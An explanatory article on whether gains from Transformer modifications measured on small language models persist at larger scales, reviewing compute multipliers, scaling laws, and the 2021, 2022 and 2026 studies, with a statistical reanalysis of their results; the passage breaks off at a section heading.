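# Whether capability improvements shown on small models survive at frontier scale

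## What it means for an improvement to survive at scale

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Companies and universities look for changes that make these models better at the same cost, such as a different network design, a better training procedure or cleaner text to train on. Training a commercial model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks, so researchers nearly always test a new idea on much smaller models first. The results don't always carry over to the large model. Some changes keep their benefit as models grow, some lose it, and a few become harmful. Others do nothing for small models but help large ones.

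### Pretraining, loss and compute

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, together with a set of rules for combining them with an input. Nearly all current models use the rules of the Transformer, a neural-network design from 2017 whose central operation, attention, draws on earlier words to predict the next one. Pretraining is the stage that sets the parameters. A developer collects a large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares this output with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

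The model's error at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If that probability was one in ten, the error is about 2.3. Pretraining loss is the average of this error over held-out text, which the developer kept out of training, and lower is better. Some papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. Loss is easy to measure, but buyers care about what a model can do, so researchers also run downstream evaluations, in which the trained model answers questions or performs other tasks.

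Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, it is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. Applying the rule to the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Frontier scale is the training compute of the largest current models. The largest estimate that the research institute Epoch AI had published by September 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 150 times the compute of Reflection AI's model.

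For a fixed compute budget, a model reaches the lowest loss at about 20 training tokens per parameter. A run's Chinchilla ratio, named after a 2022 model, is its token count relative to that amount. If developers keep the ratio constant, compute grows with the square of model size, because parameters and tokens grow together. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single GPU.

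*Signal and Noise* (2025) describes tests on small models as ubiquitous in language-model development, for instance to choose the proportions of different text sources before a large run. It warns that the results are not always reliable, partly because on some benchmarks only models with large compute budgets score above random chance.

### From loss to the compute multiplier

Loss falls with size regularly enough for researchers to fit a curve to it. A scaling law is such a fitted curve, and it gives loss as a function of parameters, data or compute. The most widely used form is

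L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the remaining letters are constants that the researcher estimates from actual runs. Both fractions shrink as the model and its data grow. E does not. It is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training removes, and whatever is left after subtracting it is the reducible loss. If a developer always splits the compute budget between N and D in the best way, the two fractions stay in a fixed proportion to each other, and the reducible loss becomes a constant times C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is compute. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and the exponent is its slope.

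A drop in loss of 0.02, for example, is hard to interpret by itself because the compute needed to achieve it depends on where the model already is on the scaling curve. Researchers therefore convert the drop into a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the baseline needs to match the modified model. They train the baseline at several sizes and fit its scaling law, then train the modified model with compute C and record its loss. From the scaling law, they estimate how much compute the baseline would need to reach that loss, and divide by C. A result of 1 means no gain, 1.5 means the baseline needs 50% more compute, and anything below 1 means the change did harm.

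Reflection AI, which calls the multiplier "compute efficiency", fits the baseline's loss as aC^b + c, where C is compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. A modified model trained with compute C to loss L then has a multiplier of ((L − c)/a)^(1/b) / C. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses the same idea to compare optimizers, the procedures that adjust the parameters during training, but connects the measured points with straight lines instead of fitting a curve.

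In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained multipliers in terms of cost. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can spend $5 million for performance that used to cost $10 million, or $50 million for performance that used to cost $100 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. His example simplifies by applying the same multiplier at both price levels, but for some improvements the multiplier changes with scale.

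*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats an improvement's multiplier as a function of compute, and a single published figure as its value at one level of compute. An improvement is scale-invariant if its multiplier stays the same as compute grows, and scale-dependent if the multiplier rises or falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same distinction for the progress of the field as a whole. Under scale-invariant progress, the gain in capability at a fixed budget is the same whether the budget is small or large.

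A small but carefully measured gain that shrank with scale came from changing how transformers track word order. Transformers commonly use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers inside the attention operation by an angle that depends on a token's position. The designer normally fixes the rotation speeds in advance. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) instead learns them during training, which adds 32 parameters, and tests this on models from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, trained at 20 tokens per parameter. The multiplier fell from about 1.07 at the smallest size to 1.034 at the largest, so roughly half of the proportional saving disappeared. The paper describes the curve as levelling off at 1.03 to 1.04, which may be right, but it tests only five model sizes and extrapolates the learning rate for the two largest from the smaller ones.

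### Settings and noise

A multiplier can also be wrong because of the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher picks before training starts. The best known is the learning rate, which governs how far the parameters move at each step. If a team tunes it for a new design but leaves the baseline on an inherited value, the new design can win without being any better. To guard against this, Karypis and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each method on all models below 1.34 billion parameters, and found that it was the same for every method at a given size. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are considerably more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so the risk of an unfair comparison is greater in small-scale tests.

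Chance can also produce an apparent improvement. Every run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the initial parameters and often the order of the data, so runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different results. The spread between them is the noise floor, and a gain smaller than this can't be distinguished from chance. Karypis and colleagues repeated their 217-million-parameter comparison with three seeds. The gap in loss was only 0.0066, but that was three to seven times the standard deviation between seeds, and the worst run with learned rotation speeds still beat the best run without them. Reflection AI found that a change in compute efficiency had to exceed 5 per cent before it could rule out noise in its own experiments. By that standard, the 3.4 per cent saving at 2.5 billion parameters could be noise.

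Noise can also hide a real improvement. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) studied Canon layers, his addition to the Transformer, which mixes each token's internal values with those of the three tokens before it. In earlier tests with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the benefit was generally not visible above seed noise. He later trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In all four settings he tried, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score on 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. The newer runs also used better text, so longer training may not account for the whole difference. Allen-Zhu cautions that a larger experiment is not automatically more trustworthy, since a baseline can be badly tuned at any size and a single run can end on a checkpoint that happens to score well.

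### Transfer across implementations and transfer across scales

When researchers say that an improvement "did not transfer", they may mean that the gain disappeared when other people rebuilt the idea in different code with a different training recipe, or that it disappeared in larger models. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) studied the first kind of transfer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt many published modifications in a single codebase, around a baseline of 223 million parameters, and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. They suspected that many of the original gains had depended on details of the original code. They did not test the modifications at a series of increasing model sizes, so their result does not show how scaling up would have affected any of them.

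An improvement transfers across scales if it persists when the model, the data or both grow. It can fail to transfer even when the code is unchanged. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested HybridNorm, which changes where in each layer the network rescales its internal values. At 1.2 billion parameters, it beat the baseline by more than three times the standard deviation between seeds. At 3 billion, under the same recipe, training collapsed with all three seeds. A recipe tuned for HybridNorm might have prevented the collapse, so the result shows only that the design failed at the larger size with those particular settings.

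A company that invents a change, tests it in its own code and trains its own large model with it needs the gain to transfer only across scales. Someone who reads about the change in a paper also needs the gain to transfer to different software. A gain might hold from the smallest to the largest model in one company's software and disappear in everyone else's, so one kind of transfer is weak evidence for the other.

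Scale can also change training conditions, such as how often text is repeated. In the full Beam run, Reflection AI's model went through the code portion of its training text 2.3 times on average. A small model trains on far fewer tokens, so with the same pool of text it would have seen no repeats, and a change that works only on fresh text would have seemed more effective than it would be at full scale. Reflection AI therefore cut the pool in proportion to the length of each small run, which kept the number of repetitions about the same as in the full run.

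### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. C is compute in units of one small run, and the baseline's reducible loss is C^(−0.05). The example compares three modifications with this baseline.

- Variant A has a reducible loss of 0.98 × C^(−0.05).
- Variant B has a reducible loss of 0.98 × C^(−0.048).
- Variant C has a reducible loss of 1.01 × C^(−0.052).

At C = 1, variants A and B both have a loss 2 per cent below the baseline's. To match them, the baseline needs 0.98^(−20) times as much compute, or about 1.5 times (the 20 is 1 divided by 0.05). The curve is so flat that even a small reduction in loss takes much more compute. For variant A, the factor stays at 1.5 at every level of compute. For variant B it is 1.5 × C^(−0.04), which shrinks as compute grows, and for variant C it is 0.82 × C^0.04, which grows.

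| Compute, in small runs | Multiplier of variant A | Multiplier of variant B | Multiplier of variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 0.86 | 1.42 |

Variant B breaks even near C = 24,000 and does harm beyond that point. Variant C breaks even near C = 145 and helps at larger scales. A researcher who tests only at C = 1 cannot tell variant A from variant B and would reject variant C. At C = 1,000,000, however, variant C is nearly as good as variant A, and variant B is worse than no change. These reversals come from exponents that differ from the baseline's by only 0.002.

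A second test at C = 100 helps a good deal. By then, variant B has dropped from 1.50 to 1.25, well outside a 5 per cent noise floor. Variant C still shows no gain, and only someone who looks at the direction of change as well as the value would keep it.

This is why researchers test on a ladder of sizes. Reflection AI ran each proposed change on models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters before the 23-billion target, and accepted it if it reliably beat the baseline's compute efficiency across those sizes without harming stability or downstream results. It found little signal in models below 0.5 billion. If tokens stay in constant proportion to parameters, the target takes about 15 times the compute of the largest test model, a far smaller increase than the million-fold one in the example. Real tests are also harder than the example because researchers aren't given the irreducible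 loss and have to estimate it from the same small runs. Lourie and colleagues found that independent estimates of it varied widely.

A single test on a small model is informative about large models for a change like variant A, but it gives the wrong answer for one like variant B or variant C. Many people think capabilities research is easy to verify by training the model and looking at its score, at least compared with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. That view assumes that tests on small models are informative about large ones.

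## The 2021 test of Transformer modifications in one codebase

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used models contained few of them. Narang and colleagues at Google saw two possible reasons. The original design might have left little room for improvement, or the changes might have helped only in the settings where their inventors had tested them. To find out, they rebuilt the changes in one codebase and trained every version in nearly the same way.

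### The design of the test

The baseline was an encoder-decoder, a Transformer in which one half reads the input text and the other writes the output. Each half had 12 layers, and the whole model had 223 million parameters. For pretraining, the team removed short spans from web text and trained the model to fill them in. A full run took 524,288 steps of 65,536 tokens each, or about 34 billion tokens.

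The team then trained each finished model further on three tasks: SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests; XSum, which involves writing a short summary of a news article; and WebQuestions, which involves answering factual questions without looking anything up. In a separate experiment, they trained each version from scratch to translate English into German.

They kept the hyperparameters fixed and, where they could, matched either the parameter count or the number of operations to the baseline's. To measure noise, they ran each version five times for 65,536 steps, an eighth of the full length. The baseline's loss in these short runs had a standard deviation of 0.005. The final losses come from one full run per version.

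### Which changes helped

The results cover 51 variants, some of them different versions of the same idea. Fifteen ended pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline. Only eight beat the baseline by more than 0.02, and all eight either used a gated activation or had far more parameters.

A gated activation changes the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every token separately after attention. In the baseline, this network turns a token's vector x into

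max(xW₁, 0) W₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned parameters and the maximum replaces negative values with zero. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several alternatives, including SwiGLU:

(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Swish is the smooth function z/(1 + e^(−z)), and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the first vector controls how much of the second passes through. SwiGLU needs three matrices and the baseline needs two, so Shazeer cut the network's width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same. He offered no theory of why SwiGLU worked.

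RMS Norm is a simpler change. Transformers rescale each token's internal values to keep them in a stable range. The usual method, layer normalisation, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. RMS Norm skips the subtraction and divides by the square root of their mean square.

A mixture of experts replaces one feed-forward network with many, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. The model can then have many more parameters without doing much more computation. The Switch Transformer, one such design, had 1.1 billion parameters in this test but used only about 5 per cent more operations than the baseline.

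The table also contains four less familiar designs. A mixture of softmaxes averages several probability distributions to predict the next token. The Synthesizer replaces or supplements attention's comparisons between tokens with patterns produced in other ways. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, combines attention with convolutions, which mix information from neighbouring tokens. The Universal Transformer applies one block of parameters repeatedly instead of giving each layer its own.

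| Version | Parameters | Steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223M | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.66 |
| SwiGLU | 223M | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.00 |
| RMS Norm | 223M | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.45 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232M | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.77 |
| Synthesizer (dense plus alpha) | 243M | 3.01 | 1.828 | 74.25 |
| Mixture of experts | 648M | 3.20 | 1.785 | 74.55 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.1B | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.38 |
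| Evolved Transformer | 217M | 3.09 | 1.863 | 73.67 |
| Universal Transformer | 84M | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.13 |

Narang and colleagues sorted the successful changes into three groups:

- minor changes, such as activation functions and RMS Norm
- changes that made the model larger or slower, such as the Switch Transformer and the mixture of softmaxes
- ideas that came from the same codebase, such as the Synthesizer and mixture of experts

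The groups overlap more than this suggests. SwiGLU counts as a minor change, but Shazeer, who also co-wrote the 2021 study, had developed it in the same codebase and at the same model size, where it lowered the loss from 1.677 to 1.636. Its success in 2021 is therefore weak evidence on whether gains survive a move to different code. RMS Norm is better evidence, since Narang and colleagues do not count it among the ideas from their own codebase.

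The baseline's SuperGLUE score was probably low by chance. More than half of the 51 variants scored higher, including many with a higher loss. Replacing the baseline's activation with GELU, a smoother alternative, left the loss unchanged at 1.838 but raised the SuperGLUE score by 4 points. In Shazeer's earlier runs, the same swap raised it by only 0.2. The loss is therefore better evidence than the SuperGLUE scores for the conclusion that most changes do not help.

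The team also repeated most of the experiment with a baseline that represented word order differently. SwiGLU's improvement in loss grew slightly, from 0.049 to 0.059. Sharing one table of token vectors between the decoder's input and output lowered the loss by 0.011 with the first baseline but raised it by 0.006 with the second. Differences that small between single runs could be noise, but they can still determine whether a modification is reported as an improvement or a failure.

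### Five explanations for the failures

Nearly all the original papers had reported gains, so Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for why they found so few, and rejected four.

"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" argues that its codebase is unlikely to be too unusual. One of the Transformer's inventors wrote the code, and several teams had achieved record results with it. In a replication of the 2017 translation experiment, the model scored 25.52 BLEU, close to the published 25.8. This is good evidence that the code trains an ordinary Transformer properly. It doesn't show that a modification would behave the same way in other code, which would have taken a second codebase to test.

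They also thought it unlikely that their tasks were unrepresentative, because the four they chose covered most of what people used Transformers for. But every model in the test was an encoder-decoder, and a later result suggests that this matters. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) describes a design found by automated search, whose two most useful changes were squaring the output of the activation function and adding a small convolution inside attention. In a decoder-only model, which continues a text, the design needed half as much compute as a strong baseline with RMS Norm and SwiGLU. In an encoder-decoder trained to fill in missing text, it only matched that baseline. A similar change could therefore have looked useless in the 2021 test and still have helped a decoder-only model such as a modern chatbot.

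Fixed hyperparameters were a more serious worry. Narang and colleagues tested this with the Universal Transformer, which has many settings to adjust and which its inventors had claimed outperformed the ordinary Transformer. With the standard settings, its loss after 65,536 steps was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. The team tried 25 configurations, but only two improved on 2.40, and the better of them reached 2.265. These improvements came from enlarging the model slightly and cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removes much of what made the design distinctive.

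The team argued that a useful change should work without special tuning, and that if sensitivity to settings were the main problem, more of the changes would have happened to work with the settings used. Two facts weaken this argument. Retuning closed about 60 per cent of the Universal Transformer's gap, so the wrong settings can substantially hurt a design's results. The settings also came from earlier work on an ordinary Transformer, which gave the baseline an advantage that luck would not even out. The team made an exception for Rezero and Fixup, two methods for keeping the start of training stable, and gave them a different optimizer, but both still finished well behind the baseline.

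To look for programming errors, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. Most replications get less checking than this, but many of the techniques still had no outside review.

"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" falls back on the explanation that changes to the Transformer often do not transfer across implementations and applications. It notes that few of the changes had come into wide use, as one would expect if this were true. Low adoption is weak support, because developers may ignore a real improvement that runs slowly or complicates their software. Several ideas that came from the same codebase did succeed, which is somewhat stronger support, though those ideas may also have suited its default settings.

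Their list leaves out the possibility that some of the original gains were never real. An inventor might have compared a new design with a poorly tuned baseline, or had a lucky random seed. Such a gain would disappear in any careful test, even one that reused the inventor's code. The 2021 experiment can't distinguish these false gains from real ones that depended on the original software, because the team did not rerun the changes in their original codebases.

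Narang and colleagues recommended that inventors test a change in several unrelated codebases, with fixed settings and repeated runs. So and colleagues did some of this when they tested Primer in three codebases with the default settings, and it beat the ordinary Transformer in all three. All three codebases came from Google, so this is a weaker test than one by outsiders, but it shows that a gain can survive reimplementation.

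### The winners in later large models

Several modifications that helped in the 2021 study became standard parts of much larger models. This makes them at least as interesting as the ones that failed, which people usually cite the study for.

In 2021, So and colleagues were already using RMS Norm and SwiGLU together as a strengthened baseline, and cited the test as evidence that they worked. PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model Google announced in April 2022, uses SwiGLU, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). *LLaMA* (2023) adopted both changes and credited PaLM for SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated activation in modern language models, and *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that most models released after 2023 with publicly available parameters use RMS Norm. Mixture of experts has also spread. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a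 40-layer model in which every feed-forward layer is a mixture of experts.

These changes have also become baselines for newer ideas. Zhao and colleagues built RMS Norm and SwiGLU into the baseline for their 2026 repeat of the test. *ParGLU* (2026) proposes a modified gated activation and compares it with SwiGLU in models of 30 to 152 million parameters, using three seeds at each size. At the smallest size, the modified activation beat SwiGLU with only one of the three seeds, and its average loss was slightly higher.

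PaLM has about 2,400 times as many parameters as the 2021 baseline. A developer who had picked RMS Norm, SwiGLU and mixture of experts from the 2021 results would have chosen methods the industry went on to use, so by that measure the small test had some predictive value.

It is harder to say how much the changes help larger models, because adoption doesn't measure their effect. Developers copy one another, as LLaMA's credit to PaLM shows, and the 2021 study may itself have encouraged people to use its winners. RMS Norm would be worth using for its speed even if it didn't improve the loss. The mixture of softmaxes and the Synthesizer also beat the baseline's loss, but neither is among the main changes that LLaMA's developers list. Finding out whether SwiGLU's gain persists requires training models with and without a gated activation at several sizes.

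### Ten architectures at different sizes

Narang and colleagues could not make that comparison because they tested only one model size. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2021 study, made it in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). They kept the codebase fixed and varied the model size, training more than 100 models from ten architectures.

The reported range is 15 million to 40 billion parameters, but only the Switch Transformer reaches the upper end, and most of its parameters are idle for any one token. The other architectures have at most about 3 billion. Every model trained for 524,288 steps regardless of its size, so the experiment tests the effect of increasing model size without training longer.

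The next table gives the pretraining loss for five of the architectures. The gated version uses GEGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU. The Performer approximates attention so that the compute it needs grows more slowly with the length of the text.

| Size (parameters of the ordinary Transformer) | Ordinary | Gated | Evolved | Mixture of softmaxes | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16M) | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 2.37 | 2.88 |
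| Small (60M) | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.04 | 1.98 | 2.44 |
| Base (223M) | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 2.23 |
| Large (738M) | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 2.16 |
| XL (2.9B) | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.45 | not trained |

The gated activation led by 0.04 at Base, the size used in the 2021 test, and by 0.05 at Large, but it had no lead at XL. Interpolating between the ordinary Transformer's sizes converts these gaps into compute multipliers of roughly 1.4, 1.3 and 1.0. The gated model's lead was larger at Tiny, but it also had more parameters there, 26 million against 16 million.

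This result counts against the idea that SwiGLU's later popularity proves the small test right. In the one direct comparison across sizes, a very similar change lost its measured benefit at 3 billion parameters, far below the size of PaLM. But this is only one run, and the downstream results do not follow the same pattern. On SuperGLUE, the gated model was 4 points behind at Large, where its loss was better, and 1.4 points ahead at XL, where its loss was the same. The gain may well persist in other training set-ups, but the published evidence here does not show that it does.

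The mixture of softmaxes kept its lead over the ordinary Transformer at every size. At XL, however, it used about 75 per cent more operations, so much of that lead may come from the extra computation.

The Evolved Transformer shows that a small test can mislead. At Tiny it was slightly ahead of the ordinary Transformer on loss and SuperGLUE, but at Base it was behind on both. In the 2021 test, at nearly the Base size, it also had a higher loss than the baseline, but a better SuperGLUE score. At XL it trailed by 0.06 in loss and 3 points on SuperGLUE, with fewer parameters (2.2 billion against 2.9 billion) but slightly more computation. The Performer started behind and improved less with size. Moving from Base to Large lowered its loss by 0.07, half the ordinary Transformer's reduction.

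Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line for each architecture, relating computation to pretraining performance. A higher slope means faster improvement as computation increases. The ordinary Transformer had the highest slope, at 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the gated version, 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer and 0.25 for the Performer. From this they concluded that the ordinary Transformer scales best, even though other designs beat it at particular sizes. They advised caution about committing to an expensive run with a design that changes attention drastically.

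The slopes are easy to overinterpret because most are based on a handful of model sizes at most, and a design that starts ahead has less room to improve. The gated version never had a worse loss than the ordinary Transformer, but its slope is lower because it started ahead and ended level. The Switch Transformer's slope, 0.23, is even less reliable as evidence of how the gain from mixture of experts changes with scale. Its loss rose from 1.56 to 1.62 between its two largest versions, and Tay and colleagues warn in a footnote that they had scaled up the largest one badly.

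They also found that pretraining loss can be a misleading guide to downstream performance when the architecture changes. The Funnel Transformer saves computation by shortening the sequence as it passes through the encoder. At XL size, its loss was 1.61, the same as the ordinary Transformer's at Large size, but it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE while the ordinary Transformer scored 78.3. ALBERT reuses the same parameters in every layer. When the team enlarged it from 15 to 34 million parameters, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its SuperGLUE score fell from 62.0 to 54.1. They suspected this was partly because the encoder and decoder also shared parameters.

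## The 2026 repeat at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

By 2026 researchers had proposed a new generation of modifications, and the small encoder-decoders in the 2021 test no longer resembled the models behind chatbots. Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the test in May 2026 with models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters and concluded that most modifications still do not transfer. Their tally needs some correction, because the statistics overstate the evidence for one of the two main winners, and two of the clearest failures are designs that other companies report as improvements in larger models.

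### One recipe for every version

The 1.2-billion-parameter baseline was a decoder-only Transformer with 24 layers. Zhao and colleagues trained every version on 23 billion tokens of English text, about 19 tokens per parameter, which is close to the compute-optimal amount. They used the same learning rate for every version and tuned nothing for individual modifications. They judged each model by its average accuracy on 12 downstream tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage.

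They count 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline, so they tested 19. Ten changed attention, three changed the feed-forward network, two changed normalisation, and four changed the residual connections, which carry information between layers.

To measure noise, the team trained the baseline three times at full length with different seeds. The scores were 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. It is unclear how much variation this captures, because according to the paper's main text each seed changed the order of the training data, but according to an appendix the order stayed fixed. The team also trained the baseline once on a different brand of chip, where it scored 48.21 per cent. Scores on individual tasks differed by up to 2.9 points between the two chips, so the averages matched closely partly by luck, but the match still makes a hardware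 fault less likely.

### Six apparent improvements

Softpick scored highest, at 49.22 against a baseline mean of 48.29, and HybridNorm came second with 48.96. Softpick changes attention, which gives every earlier token a relevance score for the current one. The softmax function then turns these relevance scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In the version that Zhao and colleagues tested, Softpick subtracts 1/n from each weight, where n is the number of tokens, and replaces negative results with zero, so the model ignores every token whose weight is below average.

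Four other changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations:

- QK-Norm rescales the vectors that attention compares.
- Sandwich Norm adds a second rescaling after each attention or feed-forward step.
- Squared ReLU is the activation function from Primer.
- Selective attention lets the model suppress tokens it no longer needs.

Seven changes were too close to the baseline to call, and six were worse. The next table covers the 12 changes the team also tried at 3 billion parameters.

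| Modification | Change at 1.2B (points) | In standard deviations | Change at 3B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | +3.2 | training collapsed |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | +0.51 | +2.5 | +0.99 |
| Squared ReLU | +0.49 | +2.4 | +0.93 |
| Selective attention | +0.45 | +2.2 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm with GEGLU | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
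| Selective attention with QK-Norm | +0.23 | +1.1 | +1.18 |
| Hyper-connections (simplified) | −2.03 | −9.8 | training collapsed |
| Attention residuals | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| Scalable softmax | −6.21 | −29.9 | training collapsed |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

Testing 19 changes at once makes a false positive more likely. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect, and researchers commonly accept a result when its p-value is below 0.05. If none of the 19 changes had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent. The Bonferroni correction compensates by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. After this correction, only Softpick (about 0.00015) and HybridNorm (0.027) remained below 0.05.

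### What three baseline runs can establish

The correction depends on accurate p-values. Zhao and colleagues calculated theirs as if they knew the spread between seeds exactly, but they had estimated it from three runs. A standard deviation of 0.21 points measured from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.11 to 1.3 points.

A t-test allows for this uncertainty. To compare one new score x with three baseline runs that have mean m and standard deviation s, it uses

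t = (x − m) / (s √(1 + 1/3))

For HybridNorm, t is about 2.76. Three runs leave two degrees of freedom for estimating the spread, which gives a p-value of 0.11 before any correction. The paper's method implies a p-value of 0.0014.

This version of the test may be too pessimistic, because the team also trained QK-Norm and Softpick three times each. Pooling all three estimates of the spread gives six degrees of freedom and lowers HybridNorm's p-value to about 0.013. Multiplying that by 19 raises it to 0.25. HybridNorm's gain at 1.2 billion parameters is therefore promising, but it comes from one run and is not yet established.

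Softpick has better support. Its three runs scored 49.22, 49.05 and 49.31, all above the best baseline run. A Welch t-test, which compares two groups of runs without assuming that they vary equally, gives a p-value of 0.0053. A strict correction multiplies that by 19, giving 0.10, so even Softpick misses the threshold. That correction is probably too harsh, because the team repeated Softpick as the strongest modification of its type, which suggests that they chose it after seeing the first score. If so, the other two runs were a fresh test of a single hypothesis, and they averaged 49.18, almost the same as the first.

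QK-Norm failed the Bonferroni test on its first run, but its three runs together give a p-value of 0.015. This is stronger evidence than there is for HybridNorm, which reverses the published ranking of the two. The largest failures (attention residuals, scalable softmax and sigmoid attention) remain significantly worse than the baseline under the t-test with two degrees of freedom, even after correction.

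### Why HybridNorm collapsed at 3 billion parameters

For the larger models, Zhao and colleagues increased the number of layers from 24 to 28 and the width by half. They kept the same learning rate and trained on the same 23 billion tokens. The three HybridNorm runs collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, soon after the learning rate peaked.

Their explanation concerns where the rescaling happens. In an ordinary modern Transformer, each step calculates an update from a rescaled copy of its input x and adds it to the original:

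x + F(norm(x))

Here F is the attention or feed-forward calculation, and the addition is the residual connection. It gives the running total a path from the first layer to the last that no rescaling interrupts. HybridNorm keeps this arrangement for attention, but for the feed-forward network it calculates

norm(x + F(x))

The main path now runs through a rescaling in every layer, so the layers' effects can multiply. This applies both to the size of the signal and to the size of the gradients, which are passed back through the layers to adjust the parameters. If each layer enlarged either by 10 per cent, 24 layers would enlarge it about tenfold and 28 layers about fourteenfold. Zhao and colleagues believe that the variance of the internal values grew with depth in this way and passed a threshold in the 28-layer model but not in the 24-layer model.

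One unlucky start can't explain collapses across three seeds, but the cause is still unclear. The gradients stayed at the baseline's level until shortly before each collapse, and in two of the runs the log shows no warning spike. The larger model was wider, and its learning rate may have been too high for this design. Developers normally adjust the learning rate for a larger model. In the DeepSeek experiments described below, it fell by more than half between models of 3 and 27 billion parameters.

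### The order of the winners at 3 billion parameters

Seven modifications with positive scores at 1.2 billion parameters finished training at 3 billion, and all seven beat the baseline again. This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone who relies on small tests. It is somewhat weaker than seven separate confirmations because Zhao and colleagues trained only one baseline at this size, and a low score on that run would have raised all seven gains. The average gain rose from 0.50 to 1.17 points, which could mean that the changes help larger models more or that the baseline scored low by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because even the smallest is about three times the typical difference between two single runs, if runs vary as much at 3 billion parameters as at 1.2 billion.

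The order of the seven changed a great deal. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and the combination of QK-Norm and GEGLU rose from sixth to first. The team reports a Spearman rank correlation of −0.27 (1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse), but the ranks in their table give −0.43. With only seven items, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Most of the seven had been within 0.3 points of one another at the smaller size, so noise alone could have changed their order.

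The top three at 3 billion parameters all include QK-Norm, so the new order may also follow a pattern. A developer who kept only the statistically significant results from the smaller test would have discarded two of those three, including the one that ranked first. The smaller test was useful for separating helpful changes from harmful ones, but much less useful for choosing the best.

The increase in scale was also modest. Model size grew about 2.5 times while the amount of text stayed the same, so the larger models were trained on only about 8 tokens per parameter. Their training compute was roughly a millionth of Epoch's largest published estimate for a real model.

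### Sigmoid attention and the gap between loss and tasks

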